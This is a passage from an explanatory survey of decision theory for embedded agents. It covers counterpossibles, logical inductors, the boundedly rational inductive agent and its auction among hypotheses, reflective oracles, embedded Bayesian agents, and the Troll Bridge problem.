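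These contracts concern counterpossibles, claims about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. Since the agent is a deterministic program, its output on a given day is a mathematical fact. If the program outputs 5, then "the agent takes the 10" is logically impossible. Mathematicians reason well about some counterpossibles. In 1993, before Fermat's last theorem was proved, they could explain that if it were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Once the theorem was proved, its negation implied every statement, including that 1 equals 2.

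A logical inductor may also give sensible answers while a sentence remains unsettled, since it has to give real weight to both possibilities. Garrabrant and colleagues find this hopeful, but they have no theorem to support it. The probability that the inductor assigns to a refutable sentence tends to 0, and none of their guarantees covers probabilities conditional on such a sentence.

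## The view that an agent should learn which choices pay

Garrabrant's agent keeps taking the 5 because it has a low estimate of the 10, which is never tested because the agent never takes the 10. One response is to design the agent so that it doesn't make such estimates. It could treat its programs as advisers, follow those whose advice yields as much as they predicted, and form no beliefs about most mathematical sentences.

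Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, turned this idea into a formal standard. They had considered maximising expected payoff with a logical inductor's probabilities, but that approach fails for the reason given in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Random exploration would help, but they did not want a theory of rational choice that requires agents to randomise.

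### Promises and records

The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In round *t* it sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory defines a reward only for the option the agent picks. The agent aims for the highest reward in the current round, whatever the consequences for later rounds.

Before each reward arrives, the agent also estimates how large it will be, and this estimate is written eₜ. In each round, each adviser, called a hypothesis, recommends one of the options and promises a reward pₜ. The theory leaves open which hypotheses the agent has to consider. A typical choice is every program whose running time in round *t* is at most a constant multiple of some limit g(*t*).

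The first condition is that the agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. Its average overestimate after *T* rounds is

(1/*T*) · Σ (eₜ − rₜ), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*.

For every margin above 0, this average must eventually stay below that margin. The condition is weak by itself, because an agent that always estimates 0 satisfies it no matter what it picks.

The second condition concerns the hypotheses. The agent rejects a hypothesis in round *t* if pₜ > eₜ, that is, if the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects. It tests a hypothesis by picking the option that the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of rₜ − pₜ over all its tests so far, so it falls whenever a reward is smaller than promised. For every hypothesis, one of two things must be true:

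- The agent rejects it in only finitely many rounds.
- Its record tends to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both conditions a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. Since one test can lower a record by at most 1, a BRIA can never permanently dismiss a hypothesis after a few bad results. It must keep testing the hypothesis as long as the hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects.

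If we rescale the payoffs in the five-and-ten problem to 0.5 and 1, one hypothesis always recommends the 10 and promises 1. Its record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it, so a BRIA can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimate must therefore be 1 from some round on, and the first condition then forces the agent to take the 10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Garrabrant's rich trader could prevent the agent from trying the 10 by betting that it pays nothing. A pessimistic hypothesis can't do this, because it only makes promises about the option it recommends.

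### Hard facts and easy ones

Suppose one option gives a certain reward of 0.6, and the other gives a reward equal to the binary digit of pi at position 10^100. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is infeasible. If nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss, the sensible choice is the 0.6.

A theory about learning needs a series of such choices, so let the reward for the second option in round *t* be the binary digit at position 2ᵗ. Suppose first that these digits look random to the agent. A hypothesis that recommends the certain option and predicts a reward of 0.6 is always correct. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.6 from some round on, and by the first condition its average reward must reach at least 0.6. The digits average only 0.5, so the share of rounds in which the agent picks the second option must approach zero.

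The agent still has to deal with a hypothesis that promises 1 for the digit in every round. It rejects this hypothesis but occasionally tests it. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.5 on average, so the record falls without limit and the agent is allowed to keep rejecting the hypothesis.

If the certain option gave a reward of only 0.4, the agent would learn to pick the digit. A hypothesis that promises 0.49 for the digit gains an average of 0.01 per test, so its record rises and the agent can't reject it forever. The same is true for any promise below 0.5. The agent's estimate must therefore approach or exceed 0.5, and the agent can get that much reward only by picking the digit in nearly every round.

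Suppose the digits follow a pattern that a program can compute within the limit g(*t*), and that half of them are 1. One hypothesis computes each digit in time. When the digit is 1, it recommends the digit and promises 1. Otherwise, it recommends the certain option and promises 0.6. Its promises are always accurate, so the agent learns to earn an average of 0.8.

By the general theorem, if an efficient program can compute Lₜ and identify an option that yields at least Lₜ in each round, then a BRIA's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of Lₜ. A similar guarantee for the lower-bound agent required a proof of each bound, but a BRIA needs only a program whose bounds turn out to be correct.

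Digits with a partial pattern fall between these cases. Suppose efficient programs can detect only that the digit is 1 in 70 percent of even rounds and 30 percent of odd rounds. The agent then learns to pick the digit in even rounds and the 0.6 in odd rounds, for an average of 0.65.

The digits "look random" if no method within the agent's own computing limits can select, in advance, an infinite set of rounds in which the digits have a different average. They must look random to a method with the agent's computing limits, not just those of the hypotheses, because the agent decides when to test. An agent that could foresee the digits might test the promise of 0.49 only when the digit was 0, and so reject a good hypothesis on biased evidence. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are random in this sense. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no result on whether one can guess the *n*th digit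 better than by chance in fewer than about *n* steps.

The same theorem covers the 1-dollar ticket that pays 100 dollars if an Ackermann digit of pi is 7. If we rescale so that losing a dollar counts as 0 and gaining 99 dollars counts as 1, declining is worth 0.01 and buying is worth 0.1 on average. A hypothesis that recommends buying and promises 0.09 leads the agent to buy, provided the digits look random in the rounds when it buys.

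The agent does not assign a probability to "the digit is 7" in any of these cases. The two conditions don't require its estimates to fit together as probabilities do, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether stronger conditions could give the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

### An auction among hypotheses

To show that a program can meet both conditions, Oesterheld and colleagues put the hypotheses in a numbered list and give each one an account, which starts at 0. Each round is an auction:

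1. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller.
2. The agent picks the option recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. For example, hypothesis number *i* might receive 1/(*n* · *i*²) in round *n*.

The agent's total overestimate is the amount by which the winning bids exceed the rewards. It can't be more than the total allowance, because no hypothesis can bid money it doesn't have. The allowances in round *n* add up to less than 1.65/*n*, so their average over many rounds tends to 0 and the first condition is met.

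For the second condition, suppose the agent rejects some hypothesis infinitely often. In each of those rounds, the hypothesis promised more than the winning bid, so it must have lacked the money to bid what it promised. But its allowances, which shrink like 1/*n*, add up without limit. It can only have lost this money in rounds when it won the auction and the reward was less than its bid. Those rounds are its tests, so its record tends to minus infinity.

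The list of hypotheses may be infinite, but a program can run only finitely many of them in a round. The designer can therefore give new hypotheses their first allowance in later rounds, and the program can ignore them until then. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to g(*t*), the agent needs time proportional to g(*t*) · q(*t*), where q can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, as long as it is easy enough to compute.

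Every BRIA needs such an extra factor, and so slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it evaluates, unless from some round on it always has only one option or an estimate of 1. If an agent ran within the same limit as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, and would never test it.

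Oesterheld and colleagues explain that a simpler learner, which ignores promises and follows whichever hypothesis has the highest average reward per test, can favor a worse hypothesis. Suppose the agent is offered a set of numbers in each round and receives the one it picks as its reward. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number. Another recommends the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. The second hypothesis is worse, but it will have the higher average if the agent tests it mostly when some numbers are above 0.5 and tests the first mostly when all of them are below 0.5. Promises prevent this because the agent compares each reward with what the hypothesis promised in that round. Random testing would also remove the bias, but it requires random numbers that are independent of the environment.

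### When the payoff depends on the choice

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, no deterministic agent can know the value of each option and pick the better one. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program picks A, and 0 if it picks B. If B is worth 1, the agent picks B, which makes B worth 0. If B is worth 0, the agent picks A, which makes B worth 1.

A BRIA avoids the contradiction because it never needs to know the reward B would have given. The only rewards it can receive are 0.5 for A and 0 for B. Whenever it follows a hypothesis that recommends A and promises 0.5, it receives 0.5, so it learns to pick A in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Another hypothesis may promise 1 for B in every round, but whenever the agent tests it, the reward is 0.

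Researchers who study multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, usually want the agent to minimise regret instead. Regret is the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it could have received by following the best adviser. An agent that always picks A does badly by this standard, because B would have been worth 1 every time. Randomising can reduce its regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues argue that regret is sometimes the wrong thing to minimise.

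Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent picks option 1 with probability *p*, option 1 pays 0.25 + *p*/2 and option 2 pays *p*/4 more. An agent that always picks option 1 earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, since option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always picks option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimising regret here means earning as little as possible. A BRIA learns to pick option 1, which corresponds to taking one box. The example won't persuade everyone, because decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem.

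### Learning about the actions one doesn't take

Two other proposals keep the logical inductor and try to train its predictions about untaken actions. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* gives each trader a possible action as input, and the trader trades on the assumption that the agent takes it. This produces a separate set of prices for each action, and the agent takes the action whose prices give the highest expected payoff. The scheme then scores the traders only on the trades they made for that action.

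Benson-Tilsen calls this a "natural baseline proposal" but expects it to suffer from spurious counterfactuals. Garrabrant's rich trader could still predict accurately for the 5 and falsely for the 10, because the scheme would score only the first prediction. In a BRIA's auction, by contrast, the agent next tries the option with the highest promise, so it soon discovers promises that are too high, and a promise that is too low doesn't stop it from trying an option.

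*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a forum post from 2018, describes an agent that also relies on optimism followed by a check. The agent has a finite list of models of its environment. Each model is a function that takes a way of choosing and returns a payoff. In each round the agent does the following:

1. It puts itself into each model and discards the model unless the expected payoff is close to the payoff it expects in reality. The permitted difference shrinks to 0 over time.
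2. For each remaining model, it estimates how much it could earn by choosing the best policy in that model.
3. It acts on the model that offers the most.

If a model predicts too high a payoff, the agent receives less than predicted and the model eventually fails the first step. The agent therefore corrects itself without random exploration. This helps when a predictor is too weak to predict rare experiments. Suppose action 2 pays 1,000 dollars, and a predictor also pays the agent 1 million dollars multiplied by the inductor's probability that the agent takes action 1. An exploring agent learns that action 2 always earns an extra 1,000 dollars, so it takes action 2 more and more often and loses the million. An agent with the right model can see that a policy of always taking action 1 earns a million, because the model also includes the policy in the predictor's calculation.

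However, the list of models must be finite. The post gives the example of a button and an endless list of models. In each model, the first few presses give an electric shock and every later press gives a reward of 1. The models differ only in the number of shocks. After each shock, there is another model in which the next press gives the reward, so the agent presses forever. A commenter suggested penalising more complicated models. The allowances in a BRIA's auction have a similar effect, since hypotheses further down the list receive less money to spend on failed promises.

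Another problem arises because the agent compares policies by putting them into a model. Suppose a predictor puts 1,000 dollars in whichever of two boxes the agent won't take, and one of the boxes is itself worth 10 dollars. If the model treats the predictor's forecast of the agent as fixed, always taking a particular box looks worth about 500 dollars. The agent then switches unpredictably between the boxes and earns about 5 dollars a round. A BRIA would learn to take the 10-dollar box, because it never receives a reward for the box it doesn't take.

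The post also reports that an optimality theorem in the original paper on asymptotic decision theory is wrong. One of the theory's inventors agreed in the comments that the proof had an error, but thought something like the theorem might still be true, because the box problem did not apply to the original version. The post replaces the theorem with a conjecture that its author suspected was false.

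### Paying for computation

A different tradition makes an agent's utility depend partly on how much it computes. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, consider someone who must say whether a number is prime. A right answer earns 1,000 dollars, a wrong one costs 1,000 dollars, and "pass" earns 1 dollar. In their framework, the agent chooses a program to produce the answer, and its utility depends on both the answer and the computation the program uses. In one version, a right answer is worth 10, passing is worth 1, and any program that takes more than 2²⁰ steps incurs a penalty of 10. A quick test that is usually right can then be better than a perfect test that exceeds the limit.

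*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) adds that randomising can be the better choice when computation reduces an agent's payoff, because a randomised test for primes may finish within a time limit that every deterministic test exceeds.

The framework also explains why someone would pay for information that is worthless by the standard calculation. Suppose a safe with a 40-digit binary combination contains a secret number worth 1 million dollars. The first 20 digits of the combination contain no information about the secret, so the standard value of learning them is 0. But if you have time to try only 2²⁰ combinations, learning those digits raises your chance of opening the safe from about one in a million to certainty, and your expected gain from about 95 cents to 1 million dollars.

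To choose a program, the agent needs beliefs about how long it will run and how often it will be right. Both are mathematical facts, so Halpern and Pass allow "impossible" states, in which a composite number is prime or a program stops at a different step than it really does. The problem description includes the agent's probabilities over these states, so the framework explains how to use beliefs under logical uncertainty but not how to form them. If the agent chooses a program after it receives the number, the best one prints the right answer without calculating it, but the agent doesn't know which program that is.

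Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, contrast this approach with one that limits computation instead of penalizing it. They study an agent with a fixed number of memory states in a world that occasionally switches between good and bad times. A safe action always yields 0. A risky action yields 1 in good times and −1 in bad times, and only the risky action gives the agent evidence about whether times are good or bad. An agent with perfect information would average 0.5 per round. In their experiments, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a switch each round, a program with five states averaged more than 0.4.

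A BRIA also works within a computing limit, and the computing time it uses doesn't reduce its reward. Its advantages over Halpern and Pass's agent are that it learns from experience which programs to trust and doesn't need a probability for every impossible state. It covers far more kinds of problem than the five-state program, but there is no comparable figure for how well it does after a given number of rounds.

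### Rare decisions and ruinous tests

The two conditions concern only the long run. An agent that picks the digit of pi over the certain 0.6 for the first million rounds can still be a BRIA. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this and argue that no theory could tell us how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. A rational agent only has to learn over time to bet sensibly on remote digits.

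The agent can take a very long time to try a better option. Suppose hypothesis *i* receives an allowance of 1/(*n* · *i*²) in round *n*, the agent is earning 0.5 per round, and only hypothesis 10 identifies a better option. That hypothesis can't outbid the others until it has saved more than 0.5, which takes over 10²¹ rounds. If the allowance shrinks with the square root of *n* instead, this takes under a thousand rounds. But bad hypotheses also receive more money. Over the first million rounds, the first hypothesis on the list would get about 2,000 to spend on failed promises, instead of about 14.

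The guarantee covers only the average reward, even in the long run. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list bids only in rounds 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, always for a worthless option. With the original allowance, it receives about 0.69 between bids, which is enough to outbid a rival offering 0.6 every time. The agent gets no reward in any of these rounds, although its long-run average is unaffected. An agent whose exploration rate falls to zero has the same weakness in rare decisions.

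The agent also has to survive its tests. If the hypotheses include every efficient program, some of them promise a reward of 1 for a ruinous option, and the agent must keep trying that option for as long as it is available. If such a hypothesis is first on the list, it can outbid 0.6 within four rounds. A BRIA's failed tests can become steadily rarer, whereas random exploration at a fixed rate takes up a constant share of rounds, but this advantage does not help if the first failure is fatal. The designer could leave the dangerous hypotheses off the list, but would have to know in advance which options are ruinous.

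The theory cannot represent such a loss. The lowest possible reward in a single round is 0, and the agent ignores how its choice affects later rounds. For the same reason, a hypothesis that recommends a small sacrifice now for a large gain later gets no credit for the gain. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a different kind of auction, in which hypotheses bid on combinations of decisions, could let the agent plan across rounds, but they do not develop it.

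## The view that an agent should predict itself as part of its world

Unlike a BRIA, a Bayesian agent can plan across rounds. It starts with a list of ways the world might work, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. It can then calculate the expected payoff of a plan over the whole future. The usual version predicts only the agent's surroundings and treats the agent's own choices as inputs. Several researchers keep the Bayesian approach but have the agent predict its own future actions as well.

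### A program that defies prediction

Suppose a program queries a predictor about whether the program will print 1 or 0, and then prints the digit that was not predicted. Any definite prediction is wrong, however much computing power the predictor has.

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) describe the same obstacle in an ordinary game. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's source code. If the first player is going to choose heads and the second can predict this, the second chooses tails. But if the first can predict that, it chooses tails as well. Neither can predict the other by running its code, because each run would contain a run of the other, without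 end. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it only answers questions about ordinary programs, and players that consult an oracle are not ordinary programs.

A probabilistic prediction can be correct even when every definite prediction would be wrong. If the predictor answers "1" with probability one half, the contrary program also prints 1 with probability one half, so that probability is a correct prediction.

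### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle extends this solution to all programs at once. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. Each query names a program M and a threshold *p*, a fraction between 0 and 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. For programs that are certain to stop and output 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

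- If the probability is greater than *p*, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The contrary program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were below one half, 1 − *x* would exceed one half and the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making *x* equal to 1. If *x* were above one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making *x* equal to 0. Only *x* = ½ is consistent, and the third rule permits it.

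Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by applying this reasoning to all queries together. A candidate oracle gives each query a probability of "yes". These probabilities determine how often each program outputs 1, and therefore which answers would have been correct. Each candidate thus has a set of corrected candidates, which can differ from one another only on queries where the program's probability of outputting 1 equals the threshold. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a relative of the Brouwer theorem used to set the prices of logical inductors, guarantees that some candidate belongs to its own corrected set and is therefore a reflective oracle. Without the third rule, the correct answer for the contrary program would jump from yes to no at one half, and no candidate would belong to its own corrected set.

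An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let *u*₀ and *u*₁ be their expected payoffs. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, which is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. It then asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If action 0 pays 20 dollars and action 1 pays 15, we rescale the payoffs to 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the 20 dollars.

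E may have to simulate a world that contains other such agents, but this doesn't cause an infinite regress, because each agent stops after a single query. In Matching Pennies, the only consistent answers make both players choose heads half the time. In general, these agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so if a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play.

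### Answers that a program can only approach

The fixed-point argument shows that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't show how to find one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. A function *f* is limit-computable if some program, given an input *x* and a number *k*, produces outputs that approach *f*(*x*) as *k* grows. The program gives a preliminary answer for any *k*, but doesn't indicate when that answer is close. Ordinary approximation is stronger because the user can choose a permitted error, such as 1/1,000, and the program stops once its answer is within that error.

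A familiar example is the question of whether a given program ever stops. A procedure can run the program, answer "no" for as long as it is running, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and is correct in the end, but nobody can tell whether a "no" is final.

The program for the reflective oracle puts all queries in a list and searches as follows:

1. At stage *k*, it gives each of the first *k* queries a provisional probability of "yes", chosen from the multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
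2. It runs the programs in these queries for *k* steps and checks whether their outputs so far contradict the provisional answers.
3. If there is no contradiction, it moves to stage *k* + 1 and refines the answers slightly. If every refinement leads to a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

Each stage has finitely many options, so the search returns to each stage only finitely often. It can't run out of options altogether, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its answers gives a path that never fails. The provisional answers therefore converge to a reflective oracle.

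No program can compute the oracle's answer probabilities to a chosen precision. If one could, a contrary program could calculate the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to the query about itself, to within 1/3, instead of asking the oracle. It would output 0 if the result was above one half and 1 otherwise. Since this program makes no random choices, the oracle would have to give a definite yes or no, and the calculation would be precise enough to tell which. The program would then do the opposite, which is a contradiction. The oracle can answer the contrary program only because that program can't calculate the oracle's probabilities.

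Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, add that some reflective oracles are not even limit-computable. If a program never stops, the oracle may assign its missing output probability in any way, and these free choices can encode any information. They also find that programs with access to a limit-computable oracle can generate every environment whose probabilities an ordinary program can calculate to any requested precision, as well as some others. Every environment these programs can generate has limit-computable probabilities.

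This means that no computer can run the agents. The output of Nisan's formula is limit-computable too. A program can list the theorems of PA, apply the formula's four lines to the theorems found so far, and print the result, which changes at most twice. Reflective oracles solve a problem about mutual prediction, but they do not bring the agent any closer to an algorithm that finishes.

### Learning about an agent of equal power

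A Bayesian agent can learn how its world works if it gave the truth positive probability at the start. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet when the world contains another Bayesian agent, because the truth then includes how that agent chooses, which depends on its beliefs about the first agent.

Leike and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and then defect from then on. The best response to this belief is a policy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs can include what the other actually does. But if each player also thinks the other might play tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider possible. Adding that response changes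 the players' beliefs, which changes the best response again.

An agent with a reflective oracle can consider every program that uses the oracle, and its own best response is also such a program. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that it had not fully stated or proved this solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which Bayesian players repeat a known game forever. They supply the proof and drop the earlier claim that each player must know that the others are Bayesian.

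Self-AIXI, another agent that can use the reflective oracle, derives from Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers all computable environments and plans over the entire future. Self-AIXI compares only the options for its next action, and assumes that its later actions will follow its learned prediction of its own behaviour. For this prediction to become accurate, the agent's actual policy must be among the policies it considers, and the reflective oracle makes this possible. But Self-AIXI still has one set of beliefs about itself and a separate set about its environment.

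### One model for the agent and its world

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, merge the two sets of beliefs. Their embedded Bayesian agent considers possible "universes". Each universe λ assigns a probability to every history of actions and observations (which include rewards), so it predicts both the agent's actions and the world's responses. The agent gives each universe a weight, and its overall prediction ρ is the weighted average.

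The agent updates these weights twice in every round, once after it acts and once after it receives an observation. Each time, universes that had predicted that action or observation gain weight. Its own actions can therefore change what it believes about the rest of the world.

To evaluate an action *a* after a history *h*, the agent performs the first of these updates in advance. It multiplies the weight of each universe by λ(*a* | *h*), the action's probability under that universe, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The new average is ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*), the probability of each observation *e* given the action. This is conditioning, which the agent built on a logical inductor also uses.

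The main alternative to conditioning is intervention, in which the agent imagines that something outside the universe sets its action, and leaves its weights on possible universes unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent gives almost half its weight to a universe where it takes only box 2 and finds the million, and almost half to one where it takes both boxes and finds box 2 empty. If it conditions, it expects about $1,000,000 from taking only box 2 and about $1,000 from taking both. If it intervenes, the chance that box 2 is full stays at about one half, so it expects about $500,000 from taking only box 2 and $501,000 from taking both. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* intervene, whereas Meulemans and colleagues chose conditioning, partly because it allows new ways to cooperate and partly because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow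 interventions.

An "embedded best response" is a policy that, after every possible history, maximises the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In this expectation, the policy replaces the agent's prediction of its own actions, and ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*) supplies the observations.

A less demanding version keeps that prediction but plans only *k* steps ahead, assuming that it will then act as its self-model predicts. Once the self-model has learned that the agent always plans *k* steps ahead, planning *k* steps and then relying on the self-model amounts to planning 2*k* steps, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, this agent comes to choose as if it had planned over the whole future.

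### Keeping every action possible

Conditioning on an action fails if the action has probability 0, so Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ must give positive probability to every finite history and to every action after it. The agent can meet this condition by giving any positive weight to a universe in which all actions and observations are random.

The chicken rule and exploration also keep every action possible. Under the chicken rule, the agent would take any action it proved it wouldn't take, and under exploration, it sometimes tries actions as experiments. The grain of uncertainty requires neither, so the agent loses nothing by having it, and it can't lead the agent into a ruinous action. It resembles the suggestion, from the discussion of Garrabrant's rich trader, that the market should assign each action a minimum probability even if the agent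 never takes it.

It also has the weakness of that suggestion, because a probability above zero makes a prediction well defined but doesn't make it accurate. Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and starts with three universes:

- In the first, with weight 0.90, the agent always takes the 5 and gets 5 dollars.
- In the second, with weight 0.09, it takes either bill with equal probability, and gets 5 dollars for the 5 and nothing for the 10.
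- In the third, with weight 0.01, its choice is random, and it gets 0, 5 or 10 dollars with equal probability.

Conditioning on taking the 10 rules out the first universe, leaving 90 percent of the weight on the second and 10 percent on the third. The expected payoff of the 10 is then 50 cents, while the expected payoff of the 5 is 5 dollars, so the agent takes the 5. After two days, its estimate for the 10 has fallen to about 6 cents. The agent has no reason to experiment, because the 10 doesn't pay more than 5 dollars on average in any of the three universes. It therefore takes the 5 forever, even though the 10 would have paid 10 dollars.

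This agent has a grain of uncertainty, because the third universe allows every history, and a grain of truth, because the first universe describes exactly what happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with a grain of truth comes to predict correctly, but the theorem covers only the history that actually occurs. In that history, the agent correctly predicts that it will take the 5 and get 5 dollars. A universe in which taking the 10 yields 10 dollars could correct the mistake if it had enough weight, but neither condition requires that weight.

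Leike and colleagues had found the same problem in agents that do not predict themselves. They describe "dogmatic" beliefs, under which an agent expects that departing from a certain policy will very probably lead to zero reward forever. In repeated Matching Pennies, such beliefs can make the second player choose heads every time while the first repeats heads, heads, tails. The second player then wins only a third of the rounds, although it could win them all by choosing the opposite of each move in the pattern.

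Their remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Limit-computable agents that use this method with a suitable oracle come arbitrarily close to best responses in every computable game, with probability tending to 1, even if they don't know the game at the start. But the method relies on exploration, which can lead the agent into an irreversible loss.

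### Uncertainty about the digits of pi

A critic could object that these agents avoid the problem that a computable agent has to solve. In the earlier example, a 1-dollar ticket pays 100 dollars if a distant digit of pi is 7. A program that calculates the digit and outputs 1 if it is 7 always stops, so a reflective oracle reveals in one query whether the digit is 7, and the agent buys the ticket exactly when it wins. The agent may be uncertain which program describes its universe, but like an agent with a halting oracle, it knows what every terminating program outputs.

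Stopping the limit-computation early doesn't produce a sensible estimate. Until the program that calculates the digit has finished, nothing contradicts any provisional answer, so the search may keep returning "certainly 7" or "certainly not 7". A logical inductor, by contrast, learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each possible value of such digits before anyone has calculated them.

Fallenstein and colleagues grant that real agents have limited computing power, but defend the idealisation because statistics and economics also use perfect Bayesian reasoners as a first approximation. Studying a perfect reasoner inside its own environment could help researchers tell which difficulties come from limited computation and which come from the lack of a clean boundary between agent and world. The contrary program supports their argument, since it makes definite predictions fail at any level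 of computing power.

Wyeth and colleagues consider how well the idealisation might describe real reasoners. People who think about each other's thoughts have to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how they stop. But the theory also assumes that all players use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They think this assumption makes more sense for one agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, and prove that it exists. It is a predictor that can handle universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

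The embedded agent's definition doesn't require an oracle. A designer could restrict the list to universes that a program can simulate quickly, and include one in which the digits on the tickets are random. If the agent faced a new ticket every day, it would come to expect a 7 about one time in ten and would buy, because any universe that calculates the digits would be too slow for the list. But the true universe would also be missing from the list, so the agent would lose the grain of truth on which the convergence theorem depends.

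## What should an agent believe about actions it will not take?

The embedded Bayesian agent that takes the 5 dollars every day has a false belief about taking the 10, which it never corrects because it never takes the 10. Any agent that compares actions needs beliefs about actions it will not take, since it takes only one of the actions it compares. The proposals differ on what should determine these beliefs.

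An agent that looks for proofs believes whatever follows logically from assuming it takes the action. An agent built on a logical inductor or a Bayesian prior uses a conditional probability, and its designers rely on experience to keep that probability accurate. On a third view, neither is enough, because "if I took the 10, I would get 10 dollars" states a further fact, and a theory of choice has to explain what makes it true. Since the agent's output is a mathematical fact, any such statement about an action it doesn't take is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause is mathematically impossible.

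With suitable precautions, all three answers can recommend the 10 in the five-and-ten problem. They come apart in a problem called Troll Bridge.

### A bridge that is safe if arithmetic is consistent

Demski presents the problem in the forum post *Troll Bridge*. He credits the results to Eisenstat and thinks that Benson-Tilsen may have added the story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the basic version, this means that the agent's proof system, PA, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

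- 10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
- 0 if the agent stays on its side

The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it checks crossing first, this means it crosses if PA proves "if I cross, I get 10", and otherwise it stays.

Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves D.
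2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By the agent's code, PA must then have proved that crossing yields 10.
4. PA has now proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it has proved that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also verify that the proof in step 3 exists and that this proof makes the agent cross. It has therefore proved that the agent crosses, and it is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
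6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. This is D, so D is true if PA proves it.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

PA also proves that staying yields 0. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that crossing yields 10, because steps 3 and 4 would turn such a proof into a contradiction. So the agent never crosses, although the bridge would have held.

Provability logic gives the same result. Crossing yields 10 only if PA is consistent, so the agent crosses exactly when PA proves "if I cross, PA is consistent". The fixed point of this equation is □⊥, so the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. As in Fallenstein's problem with the middle prize, the agent judges an action by what happens when its proof system is inconsistent.

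Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, not to its refusal to cross. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't be expected to risk crossing. But the agent should be unsure what would have happened. Instead, it reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

One commenter replied that the argument depends on what the agent does by default. Demski answered that it is already worrying if an agent's good sense depends on its default, and that one can adapt the troll to an agent with a different default.

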